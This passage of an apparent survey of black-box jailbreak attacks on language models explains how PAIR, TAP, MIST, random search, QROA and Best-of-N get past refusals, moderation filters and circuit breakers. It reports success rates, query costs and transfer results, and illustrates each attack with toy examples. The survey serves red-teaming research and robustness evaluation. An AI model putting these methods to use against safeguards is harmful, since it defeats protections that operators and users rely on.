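The main experiment used the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, which Chao and several of the same colleagues also built. The table shows the results of PAIR's direct attacks on seven models, nearly all from 2023, followed by the transfer results. The transfer columns give the percentage of successful prompts from the source model that also worked on the target.

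| Target | PAIR, direct | Queries per success | PAIR prompts from Vicuna | PAIR prompts from GPT-4 | GCG suffixes from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | – | 71% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 25% | 44% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 52% | 65% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 27% | – | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 1% | 2% | 0% |
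| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAIR's prompts transferred better than GCG's suffixes to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but not to GPT-3.5. Neither transferred to Llama 2 or the Claude models, which PAIR rarely broke even when it attacked them directly.

"Queries per success" excludes the requests on which PAIR failed, each of which used the whole query budget. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48 requests with an average of 23.7 queries each and failed on 52 after 90 queries each. That comes to about 58 queries per request, or 121 per jailbreak, which is still far fewer than GCG needs. On Vicuna, PAIR took about 34 seconds and cost about three cents per jailbreak, while GCG ran for 1.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

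GCG was still the stronger attack against Llama 2 on 50 requests from AdvBench, where it succeeded on 54% and PAIR on only 10%. On JailbreakBench, both did badly against Llama 2, with success rates of 2% for GCG and 4% for PAIR.

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, which counted only 7% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. It also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so PAIR's success rates may be too low.

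### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

A PAIR conversation follows one line of attack, and it wastes some prompts because the attacker model drifts from the original request. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Tree of Attacks* with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes several new versions of every remaining prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards versions that have drifted from the original request. TAP sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. The attack ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise, TAP keeps the prompts whose replies scored highest and starts another round.

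In the main experiments, the attacker model wrote four versions of each prompt, and TAP kept at most ten prompts per round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case of TAP that writes one version per round and discards none.

With the paint shop's chatbot, the first round might produce a direct question, a poem, a quiz and a question about brushes. The evaluator drops the question about brushes, because even a full answer would not name the colour of the sky, so TAP sends three queries instead of four. If the evaluator keeps dropping a quarter of the candidates, the second round produces 12 and sends 9, and the third produces 36 and sends 27. TAP then keeps only the best ten, so each later round produces 40 candidates and sends 30. TAP saves more queries as the tree grows, and the dropped candidates use only the attacker's computation.

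Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP and PAIR on the same 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had used:

| Target | TAP, success | TAP, mean queries | PAIR, success | PAIR, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

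TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on all five models, and it used fewer queries on the OpenAI models. The result on Claude 3 Opus is harder to interpret because TAP could send up to 400 queries and so could keep trying on difficult requests after PAIR had to stop. PAIR's budget seems to have been 60 queries, since it averaged exactly that many on Llama 2, where it never succeeded.

GPT-4 both guided TAP's search and judged the results, so any reply it wrongly scored as 10 counted as a jailbreak. Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them, and found a similar pattern.

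They then removed each of TAP's two additions in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated this version 40 times per request to give it a comparable number of queries. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4 and success fell to 72%. That drop in success is six requests out of 50 and could be chance, but Mehrotra and colleagues suggest it happened because off-topic prompts can fill the ten places and push out the useful ones.

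TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4o when a filter, Llama Guard, replaced unsafe replies with a refusal, but the average number of queries rose from 16.2 to 50. TAP's prompts transferred about as well as PAIR's. Of the 49 TAP prompts that worked on Vicuna, 7 also worked on GPT-4, compared with 8 of 47 for PAIR and none of 50 for GCG.

### Translating suffixes into sentences

PAIR and TAP do not use what gradient search can find. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Deciphering the Chaos*. They noticed that some fragments of optimised suffixes seem to act as instructions about tone or format, and that the model's replies often follow them. A different model may not recognise such instructions in garbled text but would recognise them in a normal sentence.

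Their method begins with a universal suffix optimised on an open-weight surrogate (Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments). A translator model, which can be the same model, interprets what the suffix's fragments might mean, then uses this interpretation to rewrite the request and suffix as a readable paragraph. For the paint shop's chatbot, a string of broken words about rhyme and weather might become a polite request for a rhyming forecast that mentions the sky's colour. The translator produces ten versions, and the attacker sends them to the target. The method never uses the target's replies to improve a prompt, so it does not need refusals to be informative.

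The translated prompts succeeded on an average of 81.8% of 200 HarmBench requests across seven commercial models, with at most ten queries per request. The rates ranged from 57.5% on Claude 3 Sonnet to 96% on GPT-3.5. In the same comparison, TAP averaged 46.5%, an improved version of GCG 42.6% and PAIR 30%. The ten queries exclude preparation, which required a gradient search on the surrogate.

Translation produced only part of the gain. The basic method had an average success rate of 61.8%. Adding a second suffix raised this to 68.3%, and rewording the request before translating it raised it to 81.8%. Omitting the interpretation step lowered the rate by only five points, so some of the success may have come from the translator's skill at rewriting requests. The suffix also affected the results. When Li and colleagues used the same translator on five suffixes from the same surrogate, success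 on GPT-4o-mini ranged from 42.5% to 65.5%.

### Replacing words with synonyms

An attack can also produce readable prompts without an attacker model. In *MIST* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the search replaces words in the request with synonyms and uses the target's replies to decide which replacements to keep. The better of its two versions works in three stages:

1. It replaces words at random until the target stops refusing. If a share α of random versions gets past the refusal, this takes 1/α queries on average.
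2. It puts the original words back one at a time and keeps each change if the target still answers.
3. For the words it could not restore, it tries other synonyms and keeps the one closest in meaning to the original.

Suppose the chatbot refuses to "name the colour of the sky" but answers when asked to "state the hue of the heavens". MIST restores "name", and the chatbot still answers. It restores "colour", and the chatbot refuses, so "hue" stays. It restores "sky", and the chatbot answers. The final prompt is "name the hue of the sky". The Boundary Attack on images similarly works back towards the original.

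During the search, MIST counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of common refusals. A reply can pass this test and still be useless, so Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the content was harmful. By that measure, MIST succeeded on 70% of 50 requests to GPT-4o and 62% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging 32.9 and 40.2 queries per success, while TAP succeeded on 34% and 16%. When Zheng and colleagues removed MIST's second stage, the gap between the two measures on GPT-4o grew from 6 points to 28, because many prompts had lost their original meaning and GPT-4o was answering a different question.

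TAP's 34% on GPT-4o is far below the 94% that Mehrotra and colleagues had reported on the same set of requests. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4o and different judges. MIST did better under Zheng and colleagues' conditions, but success rates from separate experiments cannot be used to rank these attacks.

### Why readable prompts need fewer queries

A language model used as an attacker has learned from its training text how people persuade, disguise requests and tell stories. Even its first prompts may therefore succeed a few percent of the time, whereas a random string of tokens would almost never succeed. The attacker starts with much of the information that GCG has to get from gradients.

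This works only if the same kinds of phrasing affect many models. Chao and colleagues think that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they are trained on similar data. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) supports this idea. It reports that a prompt assigning the target a character, developed on GPT-4o-mini, reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Qwen2.5-14B.

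However, models do not all share the same weaknesses. Only 4.7% of the MIST prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Transfer also depends on the direction. 71% of PAIR's prompts for GPT-4 worked on Vicuna, but only 27% of its prompts for Vicuna worked on GPT-4. A prompt that gets past a well-defended model will often work on a weaker one, perhaps because it had to overcome more resistance than a prompt written for the weaker model.

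### Where the approach stalls

PAIR's feedback loop may contribute less than its design implies. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that the harmfulness of a target's replies often changed little during an attack. The paper suggests that PAIR may succeed mainly because each round is another attempt, rather than because the prompts improve. This would fit the finding that most of PAIR's successes come in the first two rounds.

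*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* compared PAIR at its default budget of 90 queries with PAIR run as 512 separate one-round conversations, which removes refinement altogether. The table gives success rates on 60 JailbreakBench requests. The judge scored replies from 0 to 1, and a success was a score above 0.8 under the strict threshold or above 0.5 under the looser one. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content.

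| Target | Above 0.8, 90 queries | Above 0.8, 512 queries | Above 0.5, 90 queries | Above 0.5, 512 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 83% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with a detector | 8% | 22% | 53% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 33% | 68% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 25% | 48% |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the formula for repeated attempts would predict a success rate above 99% after 512 queries, so here too some requests must have been much harder than others. Against circuit breakers, more than 400 extra queries per request produced only three successes in 60. The looser threshold gives higher success rates, but with 512 attempts it also gives the judge many chances to count a harmless reply as a success.

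More attempts help little when the attacker model rarely writes anything that could work. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers' success also correlated with their scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which makes sense if the task is largely persuasion. A developer who tests a strong new model with an older, less capable attacker may therefore overestimate the new model's robustness.

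Attacker models can also spoil a test by giving away the answer. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) examined methods for making a model forget particular facts, and tried to recover those facts with PAIR. Sometimes the attacker model wrote the missing fact into its own prompt, so the target only had to repeat it. The researchers fixed this but could not reliably stop the attacker model from giving indirect clues, such as mentioning the Eiffel Tower when the forgotten fact is the capital of France, and they dropped PAIR from their final evaluation.

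The most basic limit of PAIR and TAP is that they carry nothing over from one request to the next. The chat history helps with the current request, but the attacker model's weights never change, and each new request starts with the same instructions and an empty history. On Vicuna, one of PAIR's three strategies found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks. PAIR still divided its conversations among all three strategies for every request, because it has no mechanism for favouring the most successful one.

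The 2026 comparison also included a small test in which PAIR's attacker model, here Llama 3 8B, was trained on high-scoring and low-scoring prompts from many requests. After three rounds of training, its success rate rose on every target except the model with circuit breakers, where it fell. But the average harmfulness score against that model had risen from 0.07 to 0.31 on the training requests. The researchers suspect the attacker model learned to ask milder questions, which more often produced slightly harmful replies but rarely ones that passed the strict threshold.

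## Searching with the target's feedback: probabilities, scores and repeated samples, 2024 to 2026

PAIR and TAP use an attacker model to revise the prompt based on each refusal. Other black-box attacks convert each reply into a number, which a search algorithm uses to choose the next prompt. The number of queries they need depends largely on how much information each reply provides.

Suppose exactly one prompt in a list of 1,024 works. An attacker who learns only whether the latest prompt worked needs about 512 tries on average. If each reply also showed which half of the remaining list contained the working prompt, ten replies would be enough to identify it. Real targets fall between these two cases. Token probabilities often show that a failed prompt came closer than the one before, while a flat refusal almost never does.

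### Searching with token probabilities

GCG needs the target's weights only for the gradients that produce its shortlist of token swaps. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, therefore let a surrogate draw up the shortlist and used the target's own probabilities to choose from it. Their attack keeps a store of the 128 best strings found so far and repeats four steps:

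1. It takes the best string it has not yet worked on.
2. It makes thousands of copies, each with one token replaced at random.
3. The surrogate estimates how likely each copy is to produce the desired output, and the attack sends the best 32 to the target.
4. The target's probabilities give each of the 32 its true score, and those that beat the worst string in the store replace it.

The surrogate was the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no refusal training. It would have been useless for preparing a pure transfer attack because it had no refusals to overcome, but it could still rank candidates well enough to reduce the number of queries to the target. P-RGF used imperfect surrogates in a similar way against image classifiers.

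Hayase and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting, output 574 harmful strings word for word. This was harder than an ordinary jailbreak, since transferred suffixes can make a model agree to help but rarely produce an exact text. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings with at most 10 cents of queries per string, and on 86% with at most 20 cents. Nearly all the failures were on strings longer than the 20-token prompt. When they doubled the prompt's length for 39 of these, it succeeded on all 39, at an average cost of 41 cents.

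Much of this was due to the attack's starting point, which matters much less in image attacks. The attack began with a prompt built from the target string, and this prompt alone worked for 28% of the strings. When the attack started from random tokens, it succeeded on only two of the 20 strings tested.

The attack also relied on a feature of OpenAI's interface, which returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens but let users raise the odds of any token. For example, if a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, multiplying its odds by 10,000 raises its probability to about one half, which puts it in the top five. Dividing the new odds by 10,000 then recovers the original value. According to *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), OpenAI then changed the interface so that these adjustments no longer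 affected the reported probabilities, and the attack stopped working.

Hayase and colleagues also built a version that needs no surrogate. It tries one random token swap at every position, then uses the step's remaining queries on the position where the swap helped most. Against Vicuna 7B, this version needed fewer queries than the original GCG to reach the same success rate, even though GCG uses gradients. That fits the researchers' view that gradients are only a weak guide when the attacker changes whole tokens.

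The surrogate-free approach was tested on OpenAI's early-2024 content moderation service, which scored texts for several kinds of harm. About a third of the 574 strings were not flagged even without a suffix. With a separate 20-token suffix for each string, all of them avoided being flagged within 50 requests. A single suffix, optimised on 20 strings over 2,000 requests, kept 99.2% of the other 554 from being flagged. Each request carried 32 texts, so this universal suffix took about 64,000 queries under the stricter rule of counting every reply.

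### Random search

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that an even simpler attack can work. They wrote a prompt template by hand, put the request into it and added a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step, their attack randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change if it raises the probability that the reply will begin with a chosen word such as "Sure".

For example, this attack could target the paint shop's chatbot, which must never name a colour. At first, the chance that its reply begins with "Blue" is 1 in 10,000. One random change raises the chance to 1 in 2,000, so the attack keeps it. The next lowers the chance to 1 in 5,000, so the attack undoes that change.

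The researchers allowed up to 10,000 steps per run and up to ten runs per request, although one run was usually enough. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4 judged the reply and gave it the top score of 10. In the last column of the table, the search for a hard request begins with a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With random search and a suffix from an easier request |
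|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | – | 100% |

Reusing a suffix doubled the success rate on Llama 2 and reduced the number of queries. PAIR cannot benefit from reuse because it starts from scratch on every request.

The results also depended on human work that query counts don't include. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and the 72% came from a template the researchers rewrote for that model. Even with the search, the usual template and suffix succeeded on only 12% of requests to R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. A template with a different structure succeeded on 90% before any search and on 100% with it. The researchers concluded that testing a model with a fixed set of attacks can badly overestimate its robustness.

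Random search needs reliable probabilities, and those from OpenAI's models were not fully reliable. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with randomness turned off, the reported probabilities still varied, so an apparent improvement during the search could be noise. This matters less when the differences the attack needs to detect are large. Hayase and colleagues measured noise of about 0.07 in their loss, but they ignored it because the best and worst strings in their store usually differed by at least 3.

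Anthropic's Claude models did not return probabilities, so the researchers could not use random search and instead tried suffixes they had prepared on GPT-4. These worked on all 50 requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none of the requests to Claude 3 Opus. Withholding probabilities therefore stops attackers from searching on the target in this way, but it does not protect the target from prompts they found on other models.

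### Scoring the text of the reply

An attacker who sees only the target's text, not its probabilities, needs another way to score replies. *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (Jawad, Chenik and Brunel, 2024) describes the Query-Response Optimization Attack (QROA), which uses a small classifier to rate each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The attack looks for the suffix with the highest average rating, using an average because the target may answer the same prompt differently each time.

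They treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide a limited number of coins between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines that might turn out to be better (exploration). One common rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average:

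score = average rating + c √(ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the attacker has tried this option, t is the total number of tries and c sets the weight of exploration.

Suppose the attacker has two endings for a question to the paint shop's chatbot. Ending A has an average rating of 0.30 after 20 tries, and ending B has 0.20 after only two. With c = 0.5, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.82, so the attacker tries B next despite its lower average. More tries can show whether B's low average was bad luck, which an attacker who always picked the higher average would never find out. If B still averages 0.20 once both endings have had 20 tries, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.41, so the attacker goes back to A.

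The rule can't be used directly on suffixes, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives 10⁴⁰ suffixes of ten tokens, too many for the attacker to try each one even once. QROA therefore trains a small neural network on the ratings collected so far to predict the ratings of untried suffixes. QROA makes random variants of promising suffixes, sends those with the best predictions to the target, rates the replies and trains the network again. The network serves the same purpose as Hayase and colleagues' surrogate, but it learns to rate suffixes only from the target's replies.

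Jawad and colleagues report success rates above 80% on a group of models including Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The approach has two weaknesses. If every early reply is a refusal with a rating near zero, the network has almost nothing to learn from. The classifier is also right only 92% of the time by its developers' measure, so a long search for high ratings will tend to find replies that it misclassifies.

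Recent attacks try to get more information from each text reply. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rating with several, which give more detail about what was wrong with a failed prompt. The method can then refine the prompt, switch to another strategy or return to the best prompt so far. Unlike PAIR, it can shift its queries towards strategies that are working. With ten queries per request, it succeeded 89.8% of the time on average across ten test settings with open-weight models.

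An attacker can also save queries by choosing more carefully which parts of a prompt to edit. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that black-box attacks waste many queries because they edit prompts too coarsely, and proposes aiming the edits at particular tokens instead. For example, if a refusal depends on two words in a 20-word prompt, an attacker who changes one word at random will hit one of those two only once in ten queries on average.

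Attacks can also record what worked on earlier requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack, Memo-Attack, in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*. It stores its experience in an organised memory and consults it for each new request. The researchers ran it on 400 requests in sequence against Alibaba's Qwen3.5. As the memory grew, the average number of attempts per request, measured over the latest 50 requests, fell from 19.74 to 10.92. This drop shows a benefit from the memory only if the later requests were no easier than the earlier ones.

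### Best-of-N: sampling without feedback

Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, such as altering capital letters or scrambling characters, and sends new versions until a judge finds a harmful reply. It does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each. It succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 52% to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers.

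Most successes came much sooner. With 100 versions of each request, the attack succeeded 41% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, at a total cost of about $9. Sending each unmodified request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

Changing the text clearly helped. With 500 attempts per request, Best-of-N succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the original wording, depending on the model. But no particular change seems to be responsible. The researchers found no pattern that distinguished successful versions from failed ones. When they resent a successful version, it worked again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so many successes came by chance from prompts that usually failed.

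With this many attempts, even a very accurate judge can record a success where there was none. For example, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one over 10,000 harmless replies. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand for this reason. Their count of successes may still be too low, because false alarms sometimes stopped the search early, and further attempts at some of those requests might have succeeded.

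An attacker can also add a long prefix of examples to each repeated request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274, although the prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests.

Tests of repeated sampling can easily go wrong, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their first experiments for *Depth, Not Breadth*. One attack sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with randomness turned off. The replies were nearly identical, so the 100 attempts amounted to little more than one. The paper recommends routinely counting the distinct replies to each request.

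They also found that the share of attempts a defence stops is a poor guide to how well it withstands a persistent attacker. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, a defence that asks the model to check each request before answering stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts per request, the self-check had failed on 12 out of 100 requests and the classifier on 10. The self-check's few failures were spread across many requests, while the classifier tended to fail repeatedly on the same ones.

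### Forecasting from a smaller test

Ten thousand attempts per request are expensive, so a developer would like to predict the result from a smaller test. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates on most models followed

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in N divides the left-hand side by the same factor.

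A rough fit to the published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, gives a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. The same curve gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. In a proper test, the researchers fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts on each text model and predicted the rate at 10,000. Their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

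The power law is surprising because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why a set of requests behaves differently in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the number still unbroken, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

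They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. The law therefore depends as much on the set of requests as on the model. Llama 3 8B did not follow it. Its success rate rose faster because Best-of-N succeeded on every request within the budget, and no group of very hard requests slowed the rise.

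Feng and colleagues use the same idea to make forecasts. If the chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, then for large N

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts in the smaller test. For example, if an attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. In their tests, forecasts from 100 attempts missed the true rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

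Such forecasts assume that requests that haven't yet succeeded follow the same pattern as those that have, and a small test can't check this. After 100 failed attempts, a request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success per attempt looks the same as one with a 1 in 5 million chance, or one that can never succeed. If some requests are impossible, the success rate will level off below 100% whatever the curve predicts. Forecasts also apply only to the attack, judge and requests that produced the data.

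Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed exponent in the first place. In Biroli's model, the chance that a particular version of a request succeeds is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

where α depends on the request, η on the random version and T on the target's randomness setting. (This α is unrelated to the one in the Beta distribution.) With α = 2, η = 3 and T = 1, the chance is about 1 in 150. A luckier version with η = 1 has a chance of 1 in 20, which shows why varying the text can help more than resending it.

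Averaged over versions, this model predicts fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution would. The exponent b then grows with N instead of staying constant, so a curve fitted to early attempts overestimates how many requests will still fail after more attempts. This would fit Hughes and colleagues' forecasts, which were too low for the easiest models, although other causes could produce the same error.

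Biroli tested the idea on 400 AdvBench requests and two small Qwen2.5 models, fitting the formula to at most 100 random versions of each request and predicting the results for up to 10,000. The predicted share of requests left unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and almost 2 for Feng and colleagues' method. At very large N, the success rate began to rise exponentially. Others had interpreted such a change as a new regime, but Biroli attributes it to the size of the benchmark, because once the attack has broken nearly every request, the curve describes only the hardest one.

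Most of the experiments, however, added noise inside the model instead of changing the text, though a check with altered characters gave similar results. The main judge also labelled far too many replies harmful, and a human audit of one model's replies agreed with only 14% of its positive verdicts. With a stricter judge, the new formula still forecast better than its rivals, but for up to 43 of the 400 requests, none of the 10,000 attempts succeeded. The data don't show whether those requests were impossible or just very hard.

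### How few queries could be enough?

The results so far suggest that attacks need fewer queries when replies reveal more. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to turn this into a mathematical limit in *Bits Leaked per Query*. They measure how much a reply reveals as the mutual information, in bits, between the reply and the fact the attacker wants to know. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

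Suppose the attacker wants to identify one of K equally likely secrets, with a chance of error no greater than ε. If each reply leaks I bits, the attacker needs at least

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. The result rests on Fano's inequality, a standard theorem that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information available.

Suppose a shop's chatbot holds a secret six-digit discount code. There are a million possible codes, so log₂ K is about 19.9. For an error of at most 10%, the numerator is about 16.9. An attacker needs at least 17 queries if each reply leaks one bit, 170 if it leaks a tenth of a bit and about 1,700 if it leaks a hundredth. The derivation assumes that the secret stays the same and that, given the secret, the replies are independent. It gives a minimum for every strategy but not a way to reach that minimum.

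Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler lower bound on the number of queries, log₂(1/ε) / I, which they apply to yes-or-no facts as well. It is too high for those. If a reply always reveals the correct answer, it leaks one bit and the attacker needs one query, but the formula gives seven for an error of 1%. If each reply points to the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 131 replies is wrong only about 1% of the time, but the formula gives 229. The rule of thumb still holds for small leaks, where the number of queries does grow in inverse proportion to the leak.

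A jailbreak also differs from the theft of a secret because the attacker doesn't have to identify anything and only needs one prompt that works. If one prompt in 50 succeeds, an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works, without learning anything from the failures. The bound therefore applies much better to attempts to extract a hidden system prompt than to most jailbreaks.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested both kinds of attack on seven models, along with attempts to recover text that a model was supposed to have forgotten, and allowed at most 2,000 queries per attack. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they were shown the model's reasoning. For GCG and PAIR, which adapt to the replies, halving the estimated leak roughly doubled the number of queries needed on every model. Attacks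 that only paraphrased a fixed prompt showed no such pattern.

Part of that relation may come from how the researchers measured the leak in the jailbreak tests. They measured how much the reply revealed about whether it was harmful, which a classifier judged from the reply itself. By this measure, an attack that succeeds once in 100 tries leaks about seven times as many bits per query as one that succeeds once in 1,000, even if failed tries give no help with later ones. The drop from a thousand queries to a few dozen is better evidence that extra outputs help attackers, because it doesn't depend on estimating bits.

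## When attacks transfer and when they fail, 2024 to 2026

If attacks transferred reliably, attackers could run the whole search on a surrogate and send the target only the finished prompt. The GCG suffixes of 2023 seemed to transfer almost that reliably to GPT-3.5. In later tests on more models, such suffixes often failed to transfer, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Suffixes that work only on some models

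Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG suffixes on 13 open-weight chat models. They rebuilt three sets of surrogates from the 2023 work: one Vicuna model, two Vicuna models, and two Vicuna models with two Guanaco models. For each set they optimised three suffixes on 25 requests, then tried them on the other models, with Llama Guard as the judge. Some models answer a few harmful requests without any attack, so they measured only what the suffix added:

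ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it,

counting negative values as zero. If a model answers 8% of the plain requests and 30% of those with the suffix, ΔASR is 22 percentage points.

The test favoured the attacker because it used the same 25 requests as the optimisation. Even so, the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Google's Gemma 7B and one model from the open-weight Starling family. There was some transfer to Guanaco and MPT. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little on GPT-4. Their results are consistent with the earlier ones, but show that success on GPT-3.5 was a poor guide to success on other models.

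The suffixes transferred especially badly to the six of the 13 models that had gone through preference optimisation for safety. This method teaches refusals through preferences between answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning teaches them through example answers. Using the six as surrogates did not help. No suffix worked on either of the two Llama 2 models unless that model was among its surrogates, so suffixes did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions.

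Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer, because the suffixes were weak even on the models they were optimised on. Three suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B gained only 4 points on average on that model, and many runs on preference-trained models reached their 24-hour limit without producing a harmful reply.

In a separate experiment, Meade and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly by training the base version of Llama 2 7B to imitate the finished chat model's replies. Across five sets of plain harmful requests, the imitation gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time and the chat model never did. But GCG broke the imitation within its first few steps, while the chat model was much harder to break. A model can evidently learn to refuse without becoming robust, and a developer who tests only plain requests would miss the difference. It is less clear whether preference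 optimisation itself provides the robustness, because the chat model was also trained on different safety data.

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper split. They prepared GCG suffixes and PAIR prompts on Llama 2 7B and sent them to six other models. The table gives the share of 520 AdvBench requests whose replies contained no common refusal phrase, and the average harmfulness of the replies, which GPT-3.5 scored from 1 to 5.

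| Target | GCG, no refusal | GCG, harmfulness | PAIR, no refusal | PAIR, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 1.05 | 56.2% | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 1.05 | 67.3% | 2.42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 3.23 | 79.6% | 1.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 3.24 | 81.8% | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 | 85.6% | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 | 72.1% | 1.77 |

Counting refusal phrases overstates the success of both attacks. PAIR's prompts avoided a refusal from GPT-4 86% of the time, but the replies averaged only 2.16 for harmfulness, so many can't have contained much harmful content. The choice of judge does not explain why GCG's results varied so much between target models. GCG scored below 2% on two Llama models and above 90% on Vicuna and Mistral, even though its surrogate was a Llama model.

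A target model's resistance to attack may therefore matter more than its family. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the better defended of two small models, transferred to Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. Similarly, PAIR's prompts had transferred more often from GPT-4 to Vicuna than from Vicuna to GPT-4.

### What a working suffix does inside a model

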